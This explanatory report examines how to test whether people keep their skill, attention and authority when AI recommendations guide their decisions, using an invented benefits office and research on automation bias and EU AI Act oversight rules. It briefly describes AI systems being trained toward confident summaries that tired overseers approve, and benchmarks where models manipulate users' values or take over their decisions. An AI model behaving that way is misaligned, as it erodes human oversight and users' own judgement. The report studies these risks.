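# Tests of whether people keep their agency when AI guides their decisions

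## What it means to keep agency when an AI advises

An AI-guided decision is one that a person formally makes after seeing an AI's recommendation, score or proposed action. For example, a radiologist may read a scan that software has already marked, or a judge may see a computed risk score before ruling on a defendant. Institutions usually leave the final decision to the person, on the assumption that a person can catch the AI's mistakes and answer for the result. That assumption holds only while the person keeps their agency, meaning the ability, willingness and power to reach their own judgement and have it determine the outcome. Researchers and some organisations now test whether people keep it.

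From here on, this report uses an invented benefits office as its example. The office has 40 reviewers, who each decide 1,000 claims a month. For each claim, an AI system processes the file and shows the reviewer a recommendation, "approve" or "refuse", with a short reason. The reviewer can open the file before pressing one of two buttons to approve or refuse the claim. Deciding against the recommendation is called an override. A reviewer who works 160 hours a month has a little under ten minutes per claim.

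Suppose the AI's recommendation is wrong on 5 claims in every 100. Each reviewer gets 50 wrong recommendations a month, and the whole office gets 2,000. A reviewer who accepted every recommendation without opening any files would still be right on 950 claims out of 1,000. A manager who looks only at accuracy could easily miss that this reviewer has stopped making decisions.

### Four things a reviewer can lose

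One reviewer has lost the skill to decide claims without the AI. Even with the claimant's file in front of her, she can no longer work out whether a part-time job with irregular pay puts the claimant over the income limit.

Her neighbour could work that out, but he is no longer attentive enough to notice when a recommendation is wrong. He presses "refuse" after page one, although the payslip that contradicts the recommendation is on page six.

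A colleague knows from the payslip that the AI's recommendation is wrong but lets it stand. Every override needs a written justification and a team leader's signature, and she still has thirty claims to process. She lacks the willingness or the authority to override the recommendation, or some of both.

A reviewer can have all of that and still have no real effect on the outcome. For example, he might override a recommendation and get a confirmation on screen, while the payment system goes on using the original recommendation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes this gap in software teams, where a review can record a rejection while the rejected action can still go ahead. The effect can also be lost earlier, when the reviewer makes his decision. If his decisions follow the recommendation whatever the file contains, his judgement doesn't affect the outcome, even though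 the override button works.

The office needs to know which of these has happened because each needs a different fix. For example, a training course won't make the payment system apply an override, and someone who can't read a payslip still won't be able to if the office stops requiring the team leader's signature.

### Felt control

Felt control is how much control people sense or report, and they can have plenty of it even after losing any of the four things above. Psychologists split it into two layers, which Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) measured separately in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*. The feeling of agency is the immediate, unreflective sense of "I did that". Experimenters measure it indirectly, by asking people to estimate the time between an action and its result. People tend to perceive a voluntary action and its result as closer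 together in time than they were, so a shortened estimate counts as a sign of the feeling. The judgement of agency is what people say afterwards, usually on a rating scale, when asked whether they were in control or caused the outcome.

The two layers, feeling and judgement, can differ. In Didion and colleagues' study, participants who gave a computer an instruction showed no immediate feeling of agency over the final result. They still judged that they had caused it when the instruction was specific and the result meant something to them. A staff survey at the benefits office would measure only the judgement.

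Neither layer measures actual control. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), a study of creative tools, treats felt agency as something to measure separately because it does not reliably track what a person contributed. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States and found the same gap. The recruiters believed they had the final say over hiring, but generative AI had often supplied the material they were judging from: the job qualifications, the interview scoring guide and the summary of what the candidate said. The researchers inferred this influence from the recruiters' accounts of their work and did not measure how many hiring decisions it changed.

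A questionnaire about control can't replace observing what people decide. In *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026), people who received a letter that carried out a different decision from the one they had requested rated the assistant about as low on pushiness as people who received the right letter did. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026) scores how far students follow AI advice separately from how far they think they do, because the two can differ.

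### Automation bias and deskilling

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), divides the resulting mistakes into commission and omission errors. At the benefits office, a reviewer makes a commission error by refusing an eligible claimant because the screen showed "refuse", and an omission error by overlooking a missing document because the screen showed no warning. The review found the bias in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals.

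*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that automation bias is most likely when a system works well, because it is then rational to spend one's attention elsewhere. Laziness is therefore a poor explanation for it. A reviewer who checks 20 files in a row and finds the recommendation right each time gains evidence that the system is reliable, but also learns to stop checking. People who do check are subject to a related effect, in which a recommendation seen first acts as an anchor and they more readily notice facts that fit it.

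Training may reduce automation bias even if it can't prevent it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias, while Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who encountered system errors during training got better at spotting them later. A certificate of attendance is therefore weak evidence that staff are attentive when they use the system.

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of use. In *AI as Teammate*, a paper on medical training, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from never-skilling and mis-skilling. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire an ability that should have formed, and mis-skilling is the acquisition of a flawed ability that is mistaken for real learning. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, mis-skilling can happen at any career stage, not just during training, when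 someone absorbs wrong AI output without verifying it.

These distinctions affect how to interpret a test result. If a reviewer does badly with the AI switched off, that doesn't by itself show deskilling. She may have joined after the AI arrived and never learned to decide a claim herself, or she may always have been mediocre. To show a loss, the office needs a measurement of her skill from before she started using the AI.

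It is not yet clear how much deskilling AI has caused. The field evidence reviewed in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) consists of one disputed observational study of doctors, a precedent from aviation and some small or correlational findings. The office also can't count on reviewers to report their own deskilling, because they may not notice it, a possibility raised in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024).

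### The irony of automation

The worry is much older than current AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes process plants and aircraft cockpits where engineers had automated the routine work and left a human operator to watch the system and take over when it failed. The paper identifies several "ironies" in this arrangement, meaning circumstances that produce the direct opposite of what one would expect.

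Bainbridge's central point is that automation can erode the skills operators need to take over. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be inexperienced. People also retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and build it only by acting and seeing what happens. Yet operators have to take over when something has gone wrong with the process, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

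She noted from laboratory studies of vigilance that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators write a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She thought it a more serious irony that the company installed the automatic system because it did the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to check that it was doing the job properly.

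A claims reviewer handles every case, so unlike a plant operator, she never sits idle for hours in front of a steady dial. But a plant in trouble eventually sets off an alarm, while a wrongly refused claim looks just like a rightly refused one until somebody appeals.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the argument to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because a person supervising an agent has fewer occasions to look for evidence or weigh alternatives, which weakens the abilities needed for supervision. Meanwhile, the agent produces plans, tool calls and reports faster than anyone can review them, and the supervisor gradually starts approving all of them.

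They also describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers often train AI systems on human approval. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training can push the system towards smooth, confident summaries that are even easier to approve. At the benefits office, this would happen if the supplier counted each press of the matching button as proof that the recommendation was right.

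Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that capabilities are advancing too fast for people to catch up. This answer is reasonable, though some of the evidence for it comes from self-reports and early laboratory findings. The slogan also conflates two causes, disuse (the supervisor no longer does the underlying task) and fatigue from supervising. Mitchell and colleagues propose regular work without AI for disuse and enforced breaks for fatigue, so an office that mistakes one cause for the other will choose the wrong remedy.

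### Four conditions for effective oversight

Bainbridge describes how oversight fails, as do Mitchell and colleagues. Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, philosophy, psychology and law, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions are met. Each condition roughly corresponds to one of the losses at the benefits office.

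Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A reviewer who no longer has any real effect on the outcome lacks it. Sterz and colleagues don't count "pseudo-options" as causal power, such as a stop button that doesn't work or actions that a workplace disregards by default.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which action would help. Loss of skill mainly weakens this access. Competence is not a separate condition, but Sterz and colleagues think a person without it is unlikely to be effective. They give the example of experienced physicians, who know better when a system's diagnosis is wrong.

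Self-control means that the person can decide on any course of action open to them and follow through. This requires attention. If overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight fails, however knowledgeable the person is. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) therefore concludes that the task has to be stimulating enough to hold someone's attention.

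Fitting intentions are those that suit the role, and they correspond to the willingness to override. Well-meaning people can lose them for ordinary reasons. Sterz and colleagues suggest that someone who must file a report after each override, and expects to have no good explanation, may leave the output alone. They also warn of a conflict when the same person both uses the AI to make decisions and checks it for errors, as all 40 reviewers do.

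The match is loose in places. Authority to override is partly a matter of causal power, since a reviewer whose team leader rejects every override request can't change the decision. Sterz and colleagues argue that automation bias can damage epistemic access, self-control and intentions at once. They also deliberately leave "sufficient" and "fitting" vague because different settings demand different amounts, so test designers have to decide how much is enough.

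Sterz and colleagues take moral responsibility to consist of causal power, epistemic access and self-control together. On this account, a reviewer whose overrides have no effect is not morally responsible for the refusals sent out under her name, although they caution against reading this as a legal rule.

### Three ways to test for the losses

In an unaided session, people do the task without the AI, which can reveal a loss of skill. With planted errors, the tester mixes recommendations known to be wrong with real ones and checks whether people catch them, which can reveal a loss of attention. With varied advice, the tester changes only the recommendation on a case and measures how much the decision changes in response, which can reveal that the person's own judgement has little effect.

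Two of these draw on the works above. Bainbridge proposed that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend both regular unaided work and planted errors. Bainbridge also saw a danger in planting errors, because operators will stop trusting a computer if someone artificially raises its failure rate.

No separate test measures willingness or authority. A reviewer who lets a planted error through may have missed it, lacked the skill to recognise it, or seen it and decided that correcting it wasn't worth the paperwork. The tester can tell these apart only by also finding out what the reviewer noticed and how well she does without the AI. Tests that vary the AI's advice measure only what the reviewer decides. To learn whether an override changes what the claimant receives, someone at the office has to follow a sample of overridden claims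 through to payment.

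## Choosing which abilities to test

A claims reviewer uses dozens of abilities, and no office can test them all. Someone has to decide which abilities staff must keep after the AI is introduced, which staff must have them, and how skilled they need to be. A practical way to start is to ask what the job would require if the AI stopped working, gave a wrong recommendation, or had to be withdrawn for good.

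*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding ways human oversight can reduce harm. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection means noticing a bad output and deciding whether to override it. Synergy means overriding the wrong outputs and leaving the right ones alone, ideally so well that the person and the AI do better together than either would alone.

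At the benefits office, a handover requires reviewers who can decide a claim from the file alone, fast enough to keep up with urgent cases. Error detection can require less, because a reviewer may notice that a payslip contradicts the recommendation without being able to work out the whole award. For synergy, she also has to know when her doubts are a poor reason to override the recommendation.

One person doesn't need to have every ability. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which means looking for patterns across many cases. Suppose an update raises the AI's error rate from 5 claims in 100 to 7. One reviewer would get 70 wrong recommendations a month instead of 50, and could easily miss the change. A quality team that rechecks claims from all 40 reviewers is much more likely to notice it, so the office should test that team for this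 ability rather than the reviewers.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, lists abilities that an office could start from. Its strictest rules for systems already allowed on the market cover "high-risk" uses. Annex III, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate who is eligible for essential benefits, so an office like the one in the example would be covered if it were in the EU. The European Commission excludes some tools from this category, such as software that only works out which case handler should assess a claim.

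Article 14 deals with human oversight. Under paragraph 4, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies and malfunctions. For example, a reviewer might need to know that the AI often misreads handwritten payslips.
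- (b) Remain aware of the risk of automation bias.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows "income over limit", the reviewer should know that this is the AI's own calculation and that no tax office has confirmed it.
- (d) Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

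Point (b) is the hardest to turn into a useful test, because a reviewer can define automation bias on a quiz and then accept 30 recommendations in a row without opening a file. The office needs to know whether she checks the files, and a test of awareness doesn't measure that.

Article 14 is also mainly about the product. The supplier must provide the system in a way that enables people to do these things, and could comply even if nobody at the office had learned to do them. The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum score.

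These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, public authorities, such as benefits offices, must make even older, unchanged systems comply by 2 August 2030.

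The same regulation weakened the Act's rule on AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level, so for now an office that wants a pass mark has to set its own. A European standard on human oversight is still in draft. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, the standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

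### Checklists and empirical tests

An office can check for these abilities on paper or by watching people work. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) is a position paper that compares the two approaches through argument, without trying either one.

An auditor using a checklist confirms that the overseer has had adequate training, that someone has told her about the risk of over-trusting AI, and that a stop button exists. This is quick and resembles the audits that organisations already do for other products. But every item can be true even if the overseer fails to stop wrong recommendations. The list also has no natural end, because an auditor could keep adding items, such as the overseer's skills or the length of her shifts.

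Many organisations will still use checklists. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act into guiding questions for developers of hiring software. They left empirical evaluation to future work.

In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set period while someone records whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. An organisation can also compare oversight arrangements, for instance by giving two groups different kinds of explanation. Such tests produce evidence about what people do, but they take money, time and staff who know how to run studies with human participants, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. Langer and colleagues add that it is unclear how often to repeat the test, for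 example after each software update or whenever staff change.

They suggest using a checklist first, then an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear answer. For the benefits office, it makes more sense to choose the method by what is being tested. A checklist is enough to establish whether reviewers have written authority to override the AI, but establishing whether they notice a missing payslip takes an empirical test, even if the checklist's answers look clear.

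Both approaches lack an agreed standard for "effective" oversight. Langer and colleagues warn that without one, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the auditor reviews it afterwards and accepts the organisation's reasons for it. An office can guard against this by writing down which abilities it will test, and the pass mark for each, before it sees any results.

### The dispute over unaided skill

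An ability is only worth testing if it is worth keeping, and people disagree about which abilities are. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reported on the argument at a health conference in New York. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon, recalled worrying that younger doctors trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen if something went wrong. Some 15 or 20 years later, he said, "they don't need to open the belly", because the technology had improved enough to handle many of those complications without open surgery.

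Another reason to let skills go is that the AI may be more accurate. Suppose a reviewer working alone gets 88% of claims right, the AI gets 95% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 1,000 claims, they will disagree on 158. The reviewer will be right on 44 of these and the AI on 114. If she overrides the AI every time they disagree, the share of correct decisions will fall from 95% to 88%.

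Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can itself introduce errors and bias. Tanner cites a Harvard-led study in which o1-preview, an OpenAI model now several generations old, matched or surpassed well-trained physicians at triaging emergency-room patients, recommending tests and managing cases.

But that calculation is for a reviewer who overrides the AI whenever she disagrees with it. If she overrides it only when a document in the file contradicts the recommendation, she might correct 30 of the AI's 50 mistakes and wrongly override 10 correct recommendations. The share of correct decisions would then rise to 97%, even though she is still less accurate than the AI when she works alone. An office that dropped her skills because the AI was more accurate on average would lose those corrections.

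How much skill a reviewer needs to check an AI's work depends on the mistakes the AI makes. She can notice that it overlooked a payslip without calculating anything. But to find a mistake in how it averaged six months of irregular pay, she has to redo the calculation or at least know how it should go. People who want to keep unaided skill argue, in line with Bainbridge's ironies, that nobody can check work they can no longer do. Taken literally, this is too strong, because checking is often easier than doing.

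Chehade's example supports dropping a skill once emergencies no longer require it. Surgeons could stop practising open surgery for those complications because better tools could handle them too. The benefits office still needs the skill if its only fallback during an outage is a person with a file. Chehade was speaking from memory and gave no figures on what happened to patients during those 15 or 20 years.

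Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, was more cautious at the same event. He said that "everybody is uncomfortable" when the AI isn't there, and that part of the job is working out which skills clinicians need to retain. Their discomfort is a good reason to test whether they perform worse without the AI, though it doesn't show that they do.

Some people want humans to keep making certain decisions, however accurate the AI becomes. Their argument is strongest where there is no agreed right answer. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that can't all be satisfied at once. A reviewer deciding whether a claimant had a "good reason" for missing an appointment faces a similar difficulty. She is judging on the public's behalf, and the claimant can reasonably expect a person to make that judgement and answer for it. The argument is much weaker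 for adding up income, because a wrongly refused claimant gains nothing from knowing that a human made the mistake.

### What follows for a pass mark

The reason for keeping an ability should determine the pass mark. If a claims office wants its reviewers to be able to work unaided during outages, the pass mark should be the lowest accuracy it would accept while the AI is off, not the AI's own accuracy. A reviewer who gets 88 claims in 100 right may be adequate for a week-long outage, and failing her for being worse than the AI would leave nobody to do the work.

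A test of error detection should measure at least how many wrong recommendations the reviewer catches and how many correct ones she overrides. If it measured only the wrong ones she catches, she could pass by overriding everything.

The office can't use accuracy to score decisions that ought to be a person's own. For those, it needs to find out whether the reviewer's decision depends on the claim or on what the screen shows.

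The marks should also reflect how much harm a mistake would do. Article 14 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the risk, and refusing to pay someone who has no other income is worse than slightly overpaying someone.

### Testing the AI instead of the person

A supplier may offer the office evidence that its AI supports human agency. Researchers have built benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that score AI assistants on this. These are useful, but they test only the assistant and don't measure what happens to its users.

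Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) chose six behaviours that they believe support agency and tested 25 AI models on them in *HumanAgencyBench*. For each behaviour, one model wrote 3,000 candidate messages from imaginary users, and the researchers used automated scoring and grouping to select 500 varied ones. Each tested model answered every message once, and another model, OpenAI's o3, graded each answer by starting from 10 points and deducting some for each fault. For example, an assistant lost 7 points for giving the full solution to a student who had asked only for guidance.

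| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | What earns a high score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | Asking for it | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | Helping without steering the user back to the money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a long passage | Pointing it out | 39.6% |
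| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | Leaving the decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for help without the answer | Guiding the user's own thinking | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | Declining and explaining the limits | 33.0% |

The averages combine very different scores. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but came last on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on maintaining social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models that followed scored between 12% and 24%.

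To check the automated grading, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people grade 900 of the answers. The model's grades agreed more closely with the average human grade than individual people's did. That supports the automated grading, though it also shows how much people disagree about which behaviour supports agency.

*HumanAgencyBench* tests single replies, but some problems appear only over several turns. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (October 2026), Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues tested ten recent models in conversations of up to six turns. They took 809 criteria from 26 benchmarks, covering matters from privacy to learning, and wrote three scenarios for each, with a teenage and an adult version. This produced 48,540 conversations across the ten models. One model played the user and pressed the assistant at planned moments, for example by stressing a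 deadline and demanding a direct answer. Another judged whether the behaviour being tested had occurred.

The assistants showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skill development, at 45.9% and 16.3%, and somewhat better on agency and purpose, at 56.0% and 43.9%. In one conversation, the assistant opened with a recommendation to a user who was weighing two jobs. When human experts reviewed a sample of the verdicts, the majority agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of cases.

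A good score on either benchmark doesn't show that a supplier's users keep their agency, because the benchmark's users are simulated. A real reviewer might ignore a good clarifying question, or lose her skills over two years with an assistant that behaves well in every conversation. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage treating their scores as a leaderboard or a target, and suggest randomised trials to find out how the behaviours affect people.

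The scores may not even carry over to the supplier's own product. One Claude model's score for clarifying questions dropped after almost any addition to the message, such as a word limit. The benefits office's AI only issues recommendations and doesn't hold conversations, so it would score badly on deferring decisions. The reviewers who use it might still be excellent at catching its mistakes. The office could reasonably use a benchmark to choose between two chat assistants, but it would still have to test its reviewers.

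### A worked choice for the benefits office

Before the office began using the AI, each reviewer decided 400 claims a month, spent 24 minutes on each, and got 88% right on average. The office now handles 40,000 claims a month, about 4,000 of them urgent because the claimant has no other income. With these invented figures, the office might choose the following abilities and pass marks.

| Ability | Who needs it | Pass mark |
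|---|---|---|
| Decide urgent claims without the AI | 15 named reviewers | 85 in 100 right, at 24 minutes per claim |
| Catch recommendations that the file contradicts | All 40 reviewers | At least 8 in 10 caught, and no more than 1 in 100 correct recommendations overridden |
| Reach their own view on "good reason" claims | All 40 reviewers | Switching the recommendation changes the approval rate by no more than 5 percentage points |
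| Notice that the AI has become less accurate | Quality team | Detects a rise from 5 to 7 errors in 100 within a month |
| Stop the AI and move claims to manual handling | Two duty managers | Done within an hour in a drill |

Ten reviewers working at the old pace could decide all the urgent claims during an outage, and the office names 15 to allow for holidays and resignations. It sets the pass mark at 85 because a mark at the old average would have failed about half the staff even before the AI arrived. If the AI were withdrawn permanently, the office would need 100 reviewers to decide 40,000 claims a month at the old pace, so it needs a hiring plan as well as a test. The 15 reviewers could train the new staff.

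The limit on wrong overrides has to be low because correct recommendations far outnumber wrong ones. Suppose a reviewer gets 950 correct recommendations and 50 wrong ones each month, and can spot only 25 of the wrong ones from the file. At the pass mark, she corrects 20 of those 25 and wrongly overrides at most 9 of the correct ones. If the office let her override 3 in 100 correct recommendations, she could get 28 of them wrong, which would do more harm than her 20 corrections do good.

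The 5-point limit on "good reason" claims is a judgement about how much influence is tolerable, and it can't be calculated. The office could also hide the recommendation from reviewers on those claims, which might be simpler than testing whether they can resist it.

For its mark to distinguish 5 errors in 100 from 7 with reasonable confidence, the quality team has to recheck about 1,000 claims a month. At 24 minutes each, that takes 400 hours, or the time of two and a half full-time reviewers. If the office can't spare them, it should accept a later warning and record that decision.

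The office also stops testing whether reviewers still know the current benefit rates by heart, because they can look the rates up even when the AI is off.

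## Taking the AI away to see what people can do alone

The benefits office wants 15 reviewers who can decide at least 85 of every 100 urgent claims correctly during an outage. To find out whether it has them, the office has to run a session without the AI and score the reviewers' decisions, because their everyday results include the AI's help.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) defines the change in a person's unaided ability as ΔK = K₁ − K₀, where K₀ is measured before a period of AI use and K₁ afterwards. A negative ΔK means the person got worse. K₀ and K₁ should both cover how long the ability lasts and whether it carries over to new problems. The work people produce with AI is a separate quantity, which can improve even when ΔK is negative.

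Ranking people by how well they work with AI can even put them in the wrong order for how well they work alone. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, October 2026) reports a study of Othello, a board game won by whoever has more discs at the end. In the study, 111 people finished a game with help from a chat assistant that knew the best next move, then finished two similar games alone. Another 100 people played all three without AI. In the first game, people with the assistant averaged 27.3 discs at the end, and those without it averaged 21.5. In the later games, the groups were only a quarter of a disc apart. Among the 97 people who finished every round, those who did better with the assistant tended to do worse alone (a correlation of −0.31, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means exactly opposite rankings).

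People who often asked for the next move scored high with the assistant and low without it. One participant typed "where?!" and then "now?" four times, won the game after a 68-second conversation, and averaged 24 discs playing alone, below the median of 28.5. People who explained their own reasoning to the assistant did better alone, though they may be people who pay attention to the board anyway.

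As a group, people who had used the assistant played as well alone as people who had never used it, so the negative correlation doesn't show that the assistant made anyone worse. But it is a good reason for the office not to choose its 15 reviewers by their assisted accuracy. Asking people how good they are won't help much either, because after the unaided games, those who had used the assistant rated their own success higher than the comparison group did, without having played better.

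### Setting up the session

The benefits office has a baseline from before the AI, when its reviewers got 88% of claims right. An office without one can still test new staff before giving them access to the AI. For staff who already use it, the first unaided session becomes the baseline for later ones, so the comparison won't show any loss that happened before that session.

Unaided scores also change for reasons unrelated to AI, such as new benefit rules or a harder mix of claims. To account for this, the office needs a comparison group that does the same work over the same months without the AI. This is easiest to arrange during the rollout. If the office introduces the AI team by team in random order, the teams still waiting can serve as the comparison until everyone has it.

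The cases need to be similar across sessions but not identical, since people remember claims they have seen. Li and colleagues chose games that required the same strategic ideas but had different best first moves. The benefits office could put one claim involving irregular pay in set A and another in set B. Half of each group should do set A first and the other half set B, so that lower scores on a harder set aren't mistaken for a loss of skill.

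A test without AI also has to check that people really work unaided, since a claims reviewer, for example, could easily use AI on her phone. In pilot studies for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked some programmers to work without AI. In one pilot, 35% of that group used it anyway, and after stricter warnings about 25% still did. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform, where they could watch screen recordings to confirm that people followed the rule. They also saw participants scroll between quiz questions to work out one answer from another, so they split the quiz over several pages.

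In another of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, programmers without AI lost time on basic Python syntax, which the study wasn't about, and only 60% of them finished both tasks. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main study. Which help to take away depends on what the test is for. Suppose the benefits office's AI also sorts the documents in each file. A test of readiness for an outage should take the sorting away too, because an outage would. If the office only wants to know whether reviewers can judge a claim, it should leave the sorting on.

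The office can announce the session or withdraw the AI without notice. Reviewers who know the date can prepare for it, so an announced session measures roughly the best they can do. A surprise session is closer to a real outage, but some of the drop in performance may come from irritation or having to adjust. Either way, the screen must make it obvious that the AI is off, because a reviewer who thinks it is still running may take the lack of a warning to mean that the claim is fine. Staff should also know in general terms that surprise sessions happen.

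Finally, the office should record when reviewers give up on a claim, as well as when they get one wrong. Suppose one reviewer attempts all 40 claims and gets 32 right, while another attempts 34, gets 30 right and passes the rest to a colleague. The second reviewer scores higher on attempted claims (88% against 80%) but lower on all 40 (75% against 80%). The time spent on each claim also matters, since a reviewer who needs an hour per claim won't keep up in an outage.

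### Performance after ten minutes of AI help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments, with 1,222 people in total, that measured both accuracy and giving up. In each one, some participants solved problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar while others worked without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor wrong answers cost them money.

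The table shows the results for those three problems. Cohen's d is the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Experiment | People analysed (AI, no AI) | Solved (AI, no AI) | Skipped (AI, no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 185, 122 | 57%, 73% (d = −0.42) | 20%, 11% (d = 0.25) |
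| 2. Fractions, improved design | 308, 277 | 71%, 77% (d = −0.19) | 10%, 7% (d = 0.10, not significant) |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 85, 83 | 76%, 89% (d = −0.42) | 8%, 1% (d = 0.42) |

The first experiment selected people for analysis in a flawed way. Participants did 12 problems before the final three, and the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12, to exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions. But the AI group did those 12 problems with the AI, so someone who couldn't add fractions could type "answer?", copy the reply and stay in the study. The same person would have been dropped from the comparison group. This check and a simple attention check removed 41 of the 163 people in the comparison group (25%) but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group (3%).

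The difference in dropout rates could account for much of the 16-point gap. If the AI group had lost people at the same rate as the comparison group, about 42 more would have dropped out. Suppose those 42 could solve 20% of the final problems alone (an invented figure) and everyone else in the AI group was as good as the comparison group. The AI group would then have averaged about 61% even if using the AI had no effect, which would explain 12 of the 16 points.

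Liu and colleagues noticed the problem themselves and fixed it in experiment 2. Everyone began with three easy fraction problems without AI, and the researchers excluded people based only on those problems and the attention check. This time they excluded similar shares of the two groups, 11.7% and 12.9%. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of solutions that participants had already seen, then removed it before the final problems so that both groups lost something from the screen.

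With these changes, the gap in problems solved shrank to 6 points but was still statistically significant (p = 0.020). The difference in skipping was not significant (p = 0.239). If the AI had no effect on skipping, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in four. The experiment is therefore evidence of a small loss of accuracy, but it doesn't confirm that people gave up more.

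Liu and colleagues suggest that results varied with how people used the AI, which the overall figure doesn't show. The 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the comparison can't show that asking for answers caused the difference. People who are in a hurry or uninterested may be more likely to ask for answers. The groups had similar scores on the opening problems, but those were three easy fractions, which can't identify such people.

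Experiment 3 used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test. Participants answered one question alone, then five with or without AI, then the final three alone. The researchers also counted an answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the text in that time. Both differences were significant in this experiment, so the evidence for reduced persistence is stronger than from experiment 2 alone. However, a single opening question is a weak check on ability.

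People in the AI group may have missed some learning rather than lost skills they already had, since they are unlikely to have forgotten how to do fractions in ten minutes. The comparison group had just practised on 11 or 12 problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake, while many people in the AI group had done much less of the work. Liu and colleagues favour another explanation, that getting instant answers makes working unaided feel harder than it did before. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. They also don't show how long the effect lasts, because the final problems came immediately after the AI was removed.

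A session long enough to compare early claims with late ones can help an office tell whether reviewers have lost skill or just need time to adjust. If they do badly on the first ten claims but are back to normal by the thirtieth, they needed time to adjust. If their scores stay low, a real loss of skill is more likely. Reviewers may also persist less in the test than they would at work, where skipping a claim leaves somebody waiting for money.

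### Experienced doctors after three months

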